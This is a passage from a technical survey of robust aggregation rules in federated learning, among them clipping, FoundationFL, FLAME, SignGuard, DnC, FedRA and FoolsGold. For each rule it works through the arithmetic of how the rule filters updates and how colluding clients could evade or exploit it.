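Pillutla and colleagues tested RFA on handwritten characters from 1,000 writers and on the lines of 628 Shakespeare roles, with each writer or role as a client. Corrupted clients held up to a quarter of the data. In one attack, these clients changed their models so that the average became the negative of what it would have been. RFA converged in every case, while plain averaging diverged except when training a language model with 1% corruption. When the corrupted clients instead trained on inverted images or reversed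 text, RFA made a linear model more accurate than averaging did, but the two methods did about equally well with neural networks.

### Limiting the length of updates

Norm bounding keeps the mean but shortens every update that is longer than a radius τ:

Agg(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ xᵢ · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ‖)

If no honest update is longer than τ, the rule leaves all honest updates unchanged. A malicious update can then differ from the honest mean by at most 2τ, so f of them can move the result by at most 2τ · f/n. This shift can still be large. With τ = 1.2 in the seven-client example, two attackers who report −1.2 lower the result from the honest mean of 1.04 to 0.4.

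Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues propose, limits each update's distance from a reference point v instead of its length:

v_new = v + (1/n) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

By default, v is the previous round's aggregate and the server takes this step once per round. Honest updates often share a large component, so they can be close to v even when they have large norms. This allows a smaller radius than in norm bounding.

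If v = 1.0 in the seven-client example, the result depends on the radius as follows:

| Radius τ | Result | Error if the 10s are malicious | Error if everyone is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.003 | 2.56 |
| 0.2 | 1.09 | 0.05 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.27 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 0.85 | 1.71 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 2.56 | 0 |

Setting the radius involves the same choice as setting f̂ in the trimmed mean, but too large a radius does less harm than too low an f̂. If the attackers send ten million instead of 10, none of the results in the table change, whereas a trimmed mean with f̂ = 1 rises to about two million.

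If the radius τ is very small, the aggregate may lag behind when honest updates change, because it can move by at most τ per step. The rule also acquires the median's bias. If the server repeats the step many times on the reports 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, the result settles at the mean, 0.4, for any radius of 0.6 or more. For a smaller radius it settles at 2τ/3, which approaches the median of 0 as τ shrinks. With more parameters, the result similarly approaches the geometric median.

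### How the radius depends on the number of attackers

The best radius still depends on f. Let ρ be the typical distance between two honest updates, and suppose that v is about that close to the honest mean. Leaving out constants, the proof by Karimireddy and colleagues has to balance two errors. Attackers can move the result by up to (f/n) · τ, and shortening honest updates can move it by up to ρ²/τ. The sum of the two is smallest at

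τ = ρ / √(f/n)

When f is zero, this radius is infinite and the rule becomes the plain mean. Centred clipping runs without f̂, but choosing the radius by this formula requires both f and the spread of the honest clients' updates.

The formula tolerates a poor estimate of f, though. If the operator's estimate is four times too high or too low, the radius is wrong by a factor of two, which increases the sum of the two errors by only 25%. Errors in the honest spread ρ, which the server has no obvious way to measure, matter more because the radius is proportional to ρ but depends on f only through a square root.

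The formal guarantee is weak. It applies only when at most 10% of clients are malicious and client data come from one distribution, and even after many steps it allows an expected squared error of up to 4,000 · (f/n) · ρ². Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants.

In an experiment with 25 clients on CIFAR-10, final accuracy was similar with clipping radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000. This suggests that accuracy is not very sensitive to the radius, but the attacks tested do not appear to depend on very long updates, so a radius of 1,000 may have worked because there was little to clip. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the rule would perform against an attacker who sends updates a thousand times too long.

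*Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah et al., 2024) sets the clipping limit from the updates themselves. The server shortens the k longest updates to the length of the next longest, then applies another robust rule. Nobody has to choose the limit, but k = ⌊2(f̂/n)(n − f̂)⌋, so it still depends on f̂, the assumed number of malicious clients. With 16 clients and f̂ = 4, the server shortens the six longest updates to the length of the seventh.

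### Momentum against small, repeated attacks

Clipping limits the damage in a single round, but attackers can shift their updates slightly in the same direction in every round. If the shift is smaller than the normal noise in honest gradients, the server cannot detect it in one round, and its effect accumulates over many. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that any rule that ignores which client sent what in earlier rounds can be left with an error of the order of (f/n) · σ²/μ that more rounds do not reduce, where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise and μ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss.

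They therefore have each client send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum:

mᵢ = (1 − β) · gᵢ + β · (previous mᵢ)

Momentum with β = 0.9 averages roughly the last ten gradients. This cancels most of the random noise but not an attacker's constant error, which makes the error easier to detect and lets the server use a smaller radius. With momentum and a suitable robust rule, the bound on the average squared gradient goes to zero as training continues.

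This result assumes that all clients have the same data distribution and that the same clients are malicious throughout. If attackers can take over different clients in each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering clients in advance to prevent attackers from switching identities, which is difficult in a system that anyone can join. Momentum also does not remove the effect of heterogeneous data, because a client with unusual data pulls the model in the same direction every round. In a large system, a client that the server rarely selects may have only an outdated average to send.

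In the main experiment, 25 clients trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Five were malicious in three of the attacks and 11 in the fourth. Centred clipping did best in almost every test. Against the two attacks that hide in gradient noise, it performed almost as well as training without attackers. Momentum generally helped the other robust rules too, so some of the improvement does not depend on clipping.

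### FoundationFL: adding copies of one update

Fang and colleagues keep the existing median and trimmed mean but change the updates that go into them. They argue that heterogeneity gives attackers room to hide, and that adding identical updates makes the whole set more uniform. In each round, their method, FoundationFL, works as follows:

1. The server finds the largest and smallest value in each coordinate, which gives two vectors, g_max and g_min.
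2. It gives each client the score sᵢ = min(‖gᵢ − g_max‖, ‖gᵢ − g_min‖).
3. It selects the update with the highest score, which is the one farthest from its nearer extreme.
4. It adds m copies of this update, by default half as many as there are clients.
5. It applies the median or the trimmed mean to all n + m updates.

In the seven-client example, the extremes are 0.9 and 10, and 1.2 has the highest score. Three copies of 1.2 raise the median from 1.1 to 1.2.

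With the median, the server only has to choose the number of copies. The trimmed mean still needs the number of values to drop at each end, which Fang and colleagues set to the true number of attackers in their main tests. Both versions assume an honest majority.

In these tests, 20 of 100 clients were malicious. Each cell in the table gives the error rate in per cent without an attack, then under the worst of six untargeted attacks, and finally the success rate of a backdoor attack.

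| Rule | MNIST: no attack / worst attack / backdoor | CIFAR-10: no attack / worst attack / backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 5 / 90 / 70 | 22 / 83 / 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 / 27 / 2 | 25 / 79 / 96 |
| FoundationFL with trimmed mean | 5 / 5 / 2 | 22 / 25 / 2 |
| Median | 5 / 23 / 2 | 25 / 84 / 96 |
| FoundationFL with median | 5 / 7 / 2 | 23 / 25 / 2 |

Fang and colleagues also tested the trimmed mean on MNIST without giving it the true number of malicious clients. When the server dropped 30 values at each end and either 10 or 20 clients were malicious, the error was at most 7%. In another test, the server sorted the updates into two clusters by direction and dropped as many values at each end as the smaller cluster had members. The error was then at most 8%. With 45% malicious clients, it was at most 12% for both the trimmed-mean and median versions, but at 50% it reached 64% and 27%,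 respectively.

### If FoundationFL copies a malicious update

FoundationFL's weak point is its selection step, and these results do not include an attack on it. Fang and colleagues argue that attackers cannot see the copies because the server creates them. But their threat model assumes attackers know the rule and all the updates, so an attacker can work out which update the server will copy.

Suppose one attacker in the seven-client example sends 10 and the other sends 5.45, halfway between the extremes. The server selects 5.45 and adds three copies. The median of the ten values is then 3.33, compared with 1.1 for the original seven. If the attackers instead send ten million and five million, FoundationFL returns about 2.5 million and the plain median still returns 1.1.

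With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, a bad selection makes 70 of the 150 values malicious. The median still falls among the honest values, but attackers can push it to about the 94th percentile of those values. The trimmed mean drops only 20 values at each end, so up to 50 malicious values remain in the average and can move it arbitrarily far. Two attackers could do the same even if the server dropped 30 values at each end. To prevent this, the server would have to drop at least f + m values at each end. With the default number of copies, a bad selection also leaves the median without an honest majority once a quarter of the clients are malicious.

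In one test, Fang and colleagues updated the model using only the selected update. The error rose to 91% under two of the attacks, so the server probably selected malicious updates. The full method kept the error between 5% and 7% under the same two attacks, but neither attack was designed to exploit the copies.

It is also unclear whether the experiments used the published rule. The paper says a high score suggests a malicious update, yet its algorithm copies the update with the highest score. When attackers send long random vectors, the published rule should tend to select those vectors, because they lie farther from the extremes than honest updates near zero. But the selected update alone gave an error of only 8% under that attack, which fits better with choosing the lowest score. Choosing the lowest score would not fix the weakness, since a client that sends the largest value in every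 coordinate scores exactly zero.

The convergence proof also leaves the question open, because it assumes that the server generates the extra updates from a clean dataset, whereas the actual method copies them from a client that may be malicious.

### Average-rKrum: estimating the number within Krum

Average-rKrum, which Yang and Imam (2025) present in *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, tries to estimate f from the distances between updates. It builds on their earlier rKrum and has four steps:

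1. For each client, the server sorts the squared distances from its update to the others.
2. It drops any distance above 2 · median − minimum, so that extreme updates do not distort the estimate.
3. It splits the remaining distances into a near and a far group, choosing the split that leaves the least variation within the groups. This gives an estimate f̂ᵢ for that client.
4. It computes each client's Krum score with f̂ᵢ, selects the lowest, and averages the n − f̂ᵢ updates nearest to the selected one.

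Suppose an honest client's distances are 0.01, 0.01, 0.04, 81 and 1,000,000. Without the filter in step 2, the best split puts only the last distance in the far group, so the estimate is 1 instead of 2. An attacker could therefore protect one malicious update by making another extremely large. The filter prevents this, but it can also remove honest clients. In the seven-client example, when distances are measured from a client that reports 1.0, the filter drops both 10s and the honest 1.2.

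Another problem is that Average-rKrum makes a separate estimate for each client, so a malicious update's score may include no honest neighbours, whereas in ordinary Krum with f̂ at least f it always includes some. If ten of 100 clients send the same malicious update, each is at distance zero from nine others and far from the remaining 90. The natural estimate is f̂ᵢ = 90, which leaves eight distances in the score, all zero. The server would then select one of the attackers and average the ten malicious updates. Capping f̂ᵢ at just under half the clients would prevent this, but the published algorithm has no such cap.

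Yang and Imam tested the method on MNIST and on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled as positive or negative. They used 100 clients, 48 of them malicious, and trained for 200 rounds. When attackers sent random values or added random noise to their updates, Average-rKrum matched Multi-Krum in accuracy and stability. Average-rKrum and the other versions of Krum failed on both datasets under label flipping. Plain averaging still worked under this attack on MNIST with heterogeneous data.

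With 100 clients, 48 is also the largest number of attackers that Krum can tolerate. A server with no information about f could have set f̂ to this maximum and obtained the same results as Multi-Krum. Yang and Imam did not test cases with few or no attackers, where an estimate would be most useful.

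## Separating malicious from honest updates within one round

For each client, Average-rKrum looks for a gap between near and far updates. A server can also look for a division in the whole set of updates and reject everything on one side, so the number of rejected clients can change from round to round. Such a defence should reject nobody when nobody attacks, still work when almost half of the clients are malicious, and keep honest clients whose data are unusual.

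### Keeping the larger of two clusters

In the simplest version, the server sorts the updates into two clusters with k-means and averages the larger one. In the seven-client example, the clusters are the five honest updates and the two 10s, so the result is the honest mean, 1.04.

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this fails. When nobody attacks, the server still discards one cluster, as it does when it clusters losses on clean data. If only the five honest clients take part, the best split puts 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 in one cluster and 1.1 and 1.2 in the other, so the server discards two honest clients and returns 0.97. When attackers outnumber honest clients, their cluster is the larger one, so the server keeps it and discards the honest clients.

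A minority of attackers can also sacrifice one update to protect the rest, as with loss clustering. If one attacker in the example sends 10 and the other sends ten million, the server averages the 10 with the five honest updates and returns 2.53.

Zhang and colleagues tested two defences that keep the larger cluster. DPFLA clusters whole updates, while FLGuardian clusters measurements from each layer of the network. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients under the worst of three attacks. Malicious clients decided in each round whether to attack, so the percentages of malicious clients are upper limits on the share attacking in any round.

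| Rule | No attack | Up to 10% malicious | Up to 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 82.0 | 37.1 | 5.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 62.1 | 31.9 | 9.8 |
| DPFLA | 81.5 | 39.5 | 2.6 |
| FLGuardian | 81.4 | 80.0 | 9.1 |

The forced split reduced performance by only about half a percentage point when nobody attacked, which is plausible if the discarded clients had data much like everyone else's. The loss would be larger if they formed a distinct group. For example, with 12 clients at 0 and four at −1, the server would drop the same four in every round.

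When 10% of clients were malicious, DPFLA failed against two attacks that keep malicious updates close to honest ones, because the two clusters no longer separated attackers from honest clients. Both defences failed at 60%. Zhang and colleagues instead propose EnCAgg, which uses a few clients known to be honest.

### FLAME: a cluster that must contain a majority

Density-based clustering can return a single cluster and leave outliers unassigned, so it does not force a split. *FLAME* (2021) uses it in a defence against backdoors. Each round has five steps:

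1. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of local models.
2. It clusters the models by these distances and admits those in the accepted cluster.
3. It measures how far each client's model has moved from the previous global model. The median of these lengths is S.
4. It shortens every admitted update that is longer than S to length S, and averages the admitted models.
5. It adds random noise from a normal distribution to every parameter, with standard deviation λ · S.

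The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, requires a minimum cluster size. Setting this minimum just above half the clients allows at most one cluster, which a minority of attackers cannot form alone. This assumes that most clients are honest, as does the median in step 3. The median covers all clients, including the rejected ones, so attackers could set S if they were in the majority.

When no clients are malicious, the server can keep them all, but it may still exclude honest clients whose updates are far from the rest. Strong heterogeneity makes this worse. Zhang and colleagues warn that scattered honest updates can look like outliers while coordinated malicious ones form a dense cluster. Suppose 45 of 100 clients are malicious and send almost identical models close to the middle of the widely scattered honest ones. The densest group of 51 may then contain all 45 malicious clients and only six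 honest ones.

Clipping and noise are meant to limit the damage from malicious models that pass the filter. *FLAME* takes the noise level from differential privacy, a theory of how much noise hides one participant's influence:

λ = (1/ε) · √(2 · ln(1.25/δ))

Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, λ is 4.8. Because the noise affects every parameter, its total length is about λ · S · √d. For a network of 50,000 parameters, this is more than 1,000 times the median update length. To keep the noise shorter than a typical update, the server needs an ε above 1,000, which makes the formal guarantee very weak. The defence therefore depends mainly on the filter and the clipping.

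### SignGuard: counting positive and negative coordinates

Small, coordinated changes are hard to find by distance. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, analyse "A Little Is Enough", in which all malicious clients send the same vector. In each coordinate, it lies z standard deviations below the honest mean:

malicious value = μ − z · σ

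The attackers submit a value z standard deviations below the honest mean, choosing z so that their values and the honest values even further below the mean form a majority. With 50 clients, ten of them malicious, a majority is 26, so 16 of the 40 honest values must lie below the malicious value. In a normal distribution, the lowest 40% of values lie at least about 0.25 standard deviations below the mean, so z is about 0.25. The coordinate-wise median then falls on or near the malicious value.

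The malicious vector can be closer to the honest mean than most honest updates are. Suppose the honest updates have a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, and a mean of 0.1 in half of the coordinates and −0.1 in the other half. Subtracting 0.25 from the mean in every coordinate gives malicious values of −0.15 and −0.35. Honest values typically differ from the mean by 1, so Krum would tend to select the malicious vector.

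Its signs are unusual, however. About half of the coordinates in an honest update are positive, while the malicious vector has no positive coordinates at all. SignGuard, the defence that Xu and colleagues built on this observation, works as follows:

1. The server computes the median length of the updates. It rejects those far above it, and applies a looser limit to short ones because they do less harm.
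2. For each update, it calculates the shares of positive, zero and negative coordinates.
3. It clusters the updates by these shares with Mean-Shift, an algorithm that moves each point towards the densest region nearby and so determines the number of clusters from the data. It trusts the largest cluster.
4. It aggregates the updates that pass both filters.

An attacker who knows the rule can evade the sign counts. In the example, the attackers could subtract 0.25 where the honest mean is positive and add 0.25 where it is negative. Their values would be −0.15 and 0.15, with half of them positive as in an honest update, but every sign would be the opposite of the honest mean's. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that overall shares lose such local information, and they add a measure of similarity between updates. That measure could expose this attack because the malicious update points directly away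 from the honest mean.

SignGuard does not need the exact number of malicious clients, but its analysis requires n to be at least 2f + 1, where n is the total number of clients and f is the number of malicious ones. SignGuard relies on this honest majority when it uses the median update length and when it selects the largest cluster. When no client attacks, Mean-Shift can put all clients in one cluster, so the server need not reject any of them.

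But the largest cluster does not have to contain a majority of the clients. If 12 honest clients form three clusters of four and five attackers form a fourth cluster, the server selects the attackers' cluster, even though only 29% of the clients are malicious. With strongly heterogeneous data, SignGuard can therefore fail when far fewer than half of the clients are malicious. The convergence proof also leaves an error with such data, even if the filters remove every malicious update.

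### DnC: searching along the main direction of variation

Coordinated attackers can stay close to the honest mean, but if they all move in the same direction, they increase the variance in that direction. DnC, short for divide-and-conquer, looks for this increase. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed it in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021). The server proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a random subset of the coordinates, to save computation, and ignores the rest.
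2. It subtracts the mean x̄ from every update and finds v, the direction in which the updates vary most.
3. It gives each update the score ⟨xᵢ − x̄, v⟩², the squared distance from the mean along v.
4. It rejects the c · f̂ updates with the highest scores, where c is a constant.
5. It repeats this with other random subsets and averages the updates that survive every time.

Suppose there are 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 10,000 coordinates in which honest updates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A typical honest update is about 100 from the honest mean. If the attackers all submit the honest mean shifted by 50 in one direction, they are only half as far from it, but 50 standard deviations out along that direction. Their updates shift the overall mean by 10 in the same direction. If the server finds this direction exactly and scores each client by its squared distance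 from the overall mean along it, each attacker scores 40² = 1,600 and each honest client about 100.

The assumed number of attackers determines how many clients the server rejects. With f̂ = 20 and c = 1, the server rejects exactly the 20 attackers when they are present, but 20 honest clients when nobody attacks. Quantum entropy scoring, the filter that Anderson and Phillips tested, avoids a fixed count by stopping once the variance is low enough, but it requires knowing the spread of the honest updates.

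DnC also needs an honest majority because its scores measure distance from the overall mean. With 45 attackers, each attacker in the example scores about 760 and each honest client about 510. If attackers make up more than half of the clients, honest clients score higher than attackers.

Differences among honest clients can lead the server to choose the wrong direction even when there are few attackers. Suppose the 80 honest clients also fall into two equal groups, one 60 units above the mean and the other 60 units below it in some other direction. The variance in that direction is 2,880, compared with about 400 in the attackers' direction. The server therefore scores updates along the line between the honest groups, where honest clients score about 3,600 and attackers about zero, so it rejects 20 honest clients and keeps every attacker.

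### FedRA: estimating the count from the scores

FedRA makes its estimate each round by fitting a statistical model to the clients' scores. Yi and colleagues use a score similar to Krum's but weight each distance by the numbers of training examples the two clients report, because honest updates from larger datasets contain less noise and should lie closer together. A malicious client that claims a very large dataset therefore gets a higher score unless its update is close to others.

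The server then sorts the scores. For each possible number k of malicious clients, it assumes that the k highest scores come from one normal distribution and the rest from another. It chooses the k that maximises

ln P(k) − (n − k) · ln σ_h − k · ln σ_m − (squared deviations)

where σ_h and σ_m are the standard deviations of the lower and upper groups, and P(k) is the chance of drawing k malicious clients in a random sample. The last term adds up each score's squared distance from its group's mean, divided by twice that group's variance. Because the server fits the variances to the same scores, this term is the same for every split with at least two scores in each group.

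Suppose the scores are 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 30 and 34. Without ln P(k), the total is −6.9 for k = 2, −10.9 for k = 3 and −19.7 for k = 0. The total is highest for k = 2, so the server rejects the two updates with the highest scores, 30 and 34.

FedRA estimates the number of malicious clients in each round, but to calculate P(k), the server must assume their number in the whole population. A wrong assumption does limited harm through P(k). With 50 clients per round and an assumed share of 10%, the expected number is five. Choosing k = 0 instead of 5 lowers the objective by 3.6, and choosing k = 22 lowers it by about 20. A clear gap between scores can outweigh either reduction, since splitting the scores into two groups gained 12.8 in the example with only seven scores. But the assumed number also determines how many neighbours each score covers. At 10%, each score covers 43 neighbours, so if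 22 of the 50 clients are malicious, every honest client's score includes at least 16 attackers.

Attackers can exploit the fit by giving up two of their clients. If these two send the same enormous update and report the same number of examples, their scores are equal, so σ_m is zero for k = 2 and −k · ln σ_m becomes infinite. The server would then reject these two and keep the attackers' other clients. A lower limit on σ_m would weaken this attack, but the published formula has none.

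Yi and colleagues sampled 50 of about 3,000 clients per round, made 10% of all clients malicious, and gave the server the true total number of malicious clients. In the direct test of the estimator, on data without heterogeneity, it did better than fixed guesses of 5 and 15 malicious clients. In the same setting on CIFAR-10, FedRA reached 61% to 65% under three attacks, while the best rule that ignores dataset sizes reached 52% to 53%. This comparison also reflects the benefit of giving larger datasets more weight.

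Weighting updates by dataset size is dangerous when the server trusts the sizes that clients report. On MNIST, the accuracy of the version of RFA that trusts them fell from 99% to 19% under the "A Little Is Enough" attack as attackers claimed more examples, while FedRA's stayed at 99%.

In the heterogeneous tests, most clients had examples of only one class. FedRA reached 58% to 59% on CIFAR-10 under the two attacks that design malicious updates directly. Under label flipping it reached 44% to 50%, compared with 50% for Multi-Krum. Yi and colleagues suggest that FedRA filtered out honest clients with large single-class datasets because few other clients resembled them. They did not vary the share of malicious clients, so they did not test FedRA without attackers or with almost half the clients malicious.

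### A probability that each client is honest

The server can give each client a weight between 0 and 1 instead of rejecting a fixed number of clients. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) derives such weights from a simple but impractical rule. Among all sets of n − f updates, the rule finds the one whose members lie closest to their own mean, and outputs that mean. The paper proves that this rule is (f, κ)-robust with κ = 4 · (1 + f/(n − 2f)). With 20 clients and f = 8, κ is 12, while no rule can achieve a κ below 2. The rule is impractical because the server would have to compare 125,970 sets in this example, and more than 10²⁸ with 100 clients and f = 40.

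Their practical method replaces this search with a probability model. Each client is malicious with probability ε. Honest updates lie around a common centre w with a common spread σ, and an update x has the density

p(x) = (1/√(2πσ²)) · exp(−‖x − w‖² / (2σ²))

A malicious update contributes a factor of 1, whatever its value. Summing over every way of labelling clients as honest or malicious gives the marginal likelihood:

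∏ₖ [(1 − ε) · p(xₖ) + ε]

Karakulev and colleagues maximise a lower bound on this product in repeated steps:

1. Start with w as the plain mean of the updates and σ² as their mean squared distance from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each client is honest: hₖ = (1 − ε) · p(xₖ) / [(1 − ε) · p(xₖ) + ε].
3. Set w to the mean of the updates weighted by hₖ, σ² to the weighted mean squared distance from w, and ε to 1 minus the average hₖ.
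4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, then output w.

The server does not have to supply f, because the procedure calculates ε. As published, however, the procedure starts by setting every hₖ to 1, which makes ε zero. Step 2 then gives 1 for every client again, so the result is always the plain mean. The reported results are much better than plain averaging, so the program used in the experiments presumably starts differently.

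The fixed factor of 1 for malicious updates is also a hidden setting. Suppose the server starts with ε = 1% in the seven-client example, and somebody changes the units in which it measures the updates:

| Updates multiplied by | Result in the original units | Clients that determine it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | the two that report 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | the five honest clients |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | all seven |

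Karakulev and colleagues divide distances by σ to remove the effect of scale, but the factor 1/√(2πσ²) in the density for honest updates reintroduces it. Dividing all updates by ten makes this density ten times higher, while the factor for malicious updates stays at 1, so every client looks more honest. The method therefore becomes more lenient if updates shrink during training.

The method estimates the honest spread and the malicious share from the same updates, which no method can do reliably for every kind of data. It therefore assumes that all honest clients have the same spread and that an update is less likely to be honest the farther it is from the center. "A Little Is Enough" exploits the second assumption. In the SignGuard example, the malicious vector is a quarter as far from the honest mean as a typical honest update. If w and σ match the honest updates, the density is 97% of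 its maximum at the malicious vector and 61% at a typical honest update, so the malicious vector gets more weight.

Karakulev and colleagues did not test this attack. They tested random updates, label flipping, backdoors, and sign flipping, in which malicious clients multiplied their updates by −4. The table shows results for 20 clients on CIFAR-10 at the stronger of two levels of heterogeneity, α = 0.5. Each cell gives the accuracy under sign flipping, then the backdoor's success rate, both in per cent.

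| Rule | 20% malicious | 40% malicious | Up to 45%, attacking intermittently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 85 / 47 | 64 / 100 | 88 / 97 |
| Geometric median | 86 / 15 | 78 / 96 | 88 / 30 |
| Multi-Krum, given the number | 90 / 8 | 88 / 8 | 89 / 8 |
| Bayesian aggregation | 89 / 8 | 88 / 8 | 89 / 8 |

Bayesian aggregation matched Multi-Krum without needing the number of attackers as input. It also matched plain averaging when no clients were malicious, and it still worked when close to half were. The coordinate-wise median reached 88% accuracy under the intermittent attack but only 64% when a constant 40% of clients were malicious, so the intermittent attack was the easier test.

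The results are weaker evidence for the value of estimating the count, because Multi-Krum also blocked the backdoor in a further test with malicious shares from 10% to 40%, even though it always averaged 12 of the 20 updates. The results also don't cover strong heterogeneity, since α = 0.5 is much milder than the α = 0.1 at which Chen, Zhang and Huang found large losses.

### ProDiGy: distrusting updates that are too similar

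Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, tested their method, ProDiGy, at α = 0.1. They observe that heterogeneous honest clients differ from each other, while colluding attackers often send almost the same update. ProDiGy therefore rewards clients for being moderately close to many others, but penalises them for having near-copies. It does not estimate the number of attackers and takes f̂ as an input:

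1. For each client, the server sorts the squared distances to the other updates, ignores the f̂ − 1 smallest and the f̂ largest, and adds up the rest. The proximity score is 1 divided by this sum.
2. It takes the client's update together with its f̂ − 1 nearest neighbours. The dissimilarity score is their standard deviation divided by the length of their mean.
3. It multiplies the two scores, sets the f̂ lowest products to zero, and averages the updates with the products as weights.

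In the seven-client example with f̂ = 2, the two updates of 10 are identical, so their dissimilarity scores are zero. The two honest updates of 1.0 also score zero, so the server averages the other three and returns about 1.07. Honest clients are unlikely to agree exactly in a large network, but the penalty can also affect those with very similar data.

In the main test on CIFAR-10, three of ten clients were malicious. To help the competing robust rules, Ergisi and colleagues added nearest-neighbour mixing and supplied the true number of malicious clients, f. The table shows percentage accuracy when clients took ten training steps per round without momentum.

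| Rule | No attack | A Little Is Enough | Sign flipping | Worst of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, no mixing | 75.3 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Median | 77.1 | 11.7 | 67.8 | 11.7 |
| Geometric median | 76.7 | 21.0 | 69.4 | 21.0 |
| Krum | 74.1 | 14.1 | 67.8 | 14.1 |
| Centred clipping | 76.6 | 23.7 | 65.9 | 23.7 |
| ProDiGy | 74.7 | 66.1 | 61.5 | 61.5 |

Without an attack, ProDiGy was within a percentage point of plain averaging here, even though f̂ was three too high. The gap was 3.7 points when clients used momentum. ProDiGy's large advantage under "A Little Is Enough" fits its design, because the attackers in that test all sent the same vector. Attackers could try to avoid the similarity penalty by adding different random noise to each copy. Ergisi and colleagues leave the best strategy for colluding attackers to future work.

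Sign flipping is harder for ProDiGy to defend against because each attacker reverses its own update, so the malicious updates differ from each other as much as honest ones do. With 20 clients, ProDiGy's accuracy under this attack was 60% when 10% of clients were malicious, 47% at 20%, and 37% at 30%. The other robust rules did better at all three levels, with accuracies of 43% to 48% when 30% of clients were malicious. Ergisi and colleagues inspected the distances between updates in one round and found that a malicious update was closer to an honest update than another honest update was.

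The ProDiGy paper did not test more than 30% malicious clients. The proximity score also uses fewer distances as f̂, the assumed number of malicious clients, approaches half the total. With ten clients, it uses four distances when f̂ = 3 but only two when f̂ = 4. The paper reports that ProDiGy works best when f̂ is accurate and suggests adding a way to estimate it.

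## Using similarity between attackers and behaviour over many rounds

ProDiGy penalises near-identical updates, but it compares updates only within a single round, where random noise can hide that two clients share a goal. A server that keeps records can add up each client's updates across rounds and compare the totals. It can also check whether a client's latest update fits its earlier ones. Neither check requires clean data or the number of attackers, but the server has to recognise returning clients.

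### FoolsGold: lowering the weight of clients that resemble each other

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, show that an attacker may need only a few fake clients. Ten honest clients each held the MNIST images of one digit, and each fake client held 1s labelled as 7s. Under plain averaging, one fake client made the model classify 36% of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96%. Only one honest client had any 1s, so the updates from two fake clients outweighed its update, even though ten of the twelve clients were honest.

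Like ProDiGy, the defence that Fung and colleagues propose, FoolsGold, relies on attackers resembling each other more than honest clients do, so heterogeneity helps it. Each round has six steps:

1. The server adds each client's new update to the sum of its earlier ones.
2. It computes the cosine similarity cᵢⱼ between the sums of every two clients, using only the output layer of the network.
3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client, vᵢ. If vⱼ is higher than vᵢ, it multiplies cᵢⱼ by vᵢ/vⱼ. This protects an honest client that happens to resemble a fake one.
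4. It gives client i the weight αᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ cᵢⱼ, and divides all weights by the largest.
5. It replaces each weight with κ · (ln(αᵢ/(1 − αᵢ)) + 0.5), cut off at 0 and 1. The experiments use κ = 1.
6. It multiplies each client's current update by its weight and adds the results to the model.

Suppose two fake clients have a similarity of 0.98, and an honest client has a similarity of 0.3 to one of them and 0.2 to the other. Step 3 lowers the 0.3 to 0.09. After step 4, the honest client has a weight of 1 and each fake client has a weight of 0.02, which step 5 lowers to 0.

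With κ = 1, step 5 sets every weight below about 0.38 to 0 and every weight above about 0.62 to 1. Without this step, 990 fake clients with a weight of 0.02 each would have a combined weight of 19.8, almost twice that of ten honest clients. When Fung and colleagues tested these numbers of clients, the full method stopped the attack, but the attack succeeded without step 5.

FoolsGold has no setting for the number of attackers because a client's weight depends on how similar its updates are to those of its closest match. Extra fake clients that send similar updates only give the server more matches to find. The method needs at least one honest client with data for each class, since otherwise no client would train the model correctly on that class.

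In a comparison with ten honest clients and up to nine fake ones, FoolsGold kept working, while Multi-Krum failed once more than a third of the clients were fake, even though it was given their exact number. With five fake clients, the attack succeeded in less than 1% of cases for every mixture of shared and separate data that Fung and colleagues tried, on both handwritten digits and faces. In most of these experiments, however, they compared only current updates, so the results are better evidence for using similarity than for using history. In a separate test, where clients computed each update from a single image, which makes updates very noisy, using the history stopped an attack that otherwise succeeded.

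### Lone attackers, varied updates and similar honest clients

A lone attacker has no other attacker to resemble, and FoolsGold performed worst in the tests with one malicious client. Fung and colleagues suggest running it together with Multi-Krum set to f̂ = 1. In their test, the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five fake clients at the same time. But it again relies on an assumed number of attackers, which two independent attackers with different goals would exceed.

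Fake clients can also make their updates look different from each other. If two of them want to add the vector a, one can send a + ζ and the other a − ζ, where ζ is perpendicular to a and has the same length. The two updates then have a cosine of 0, so both get full weight, and their sum is still 2a. If the attacker uses the same ζ in every round, comparing the clients' histories does not expose the pair either.

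The noise disrupts the attack least when it is added to parameters that hardly affect predictions, such as those for the black margins of digit images. Fung and colleagues therefore let the server compare only the most influential parameters. On MNIST, the noisy attack succeeded when the server compared all parameters and failed when it compared fewer than the top 10%. When it compared only the top 1%, honest clients began to look like colluders, and accuracy fell.

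In another attack, fake clients send poisoned updates only when their histories are dissimilar enough. In one test with a very strict limit on similarity, the attacker needed at least ten fake clients for every honest client with opposing data. Fung and colleagues concede that an informed attacker with enough fake clients can defeat FoolsGold.

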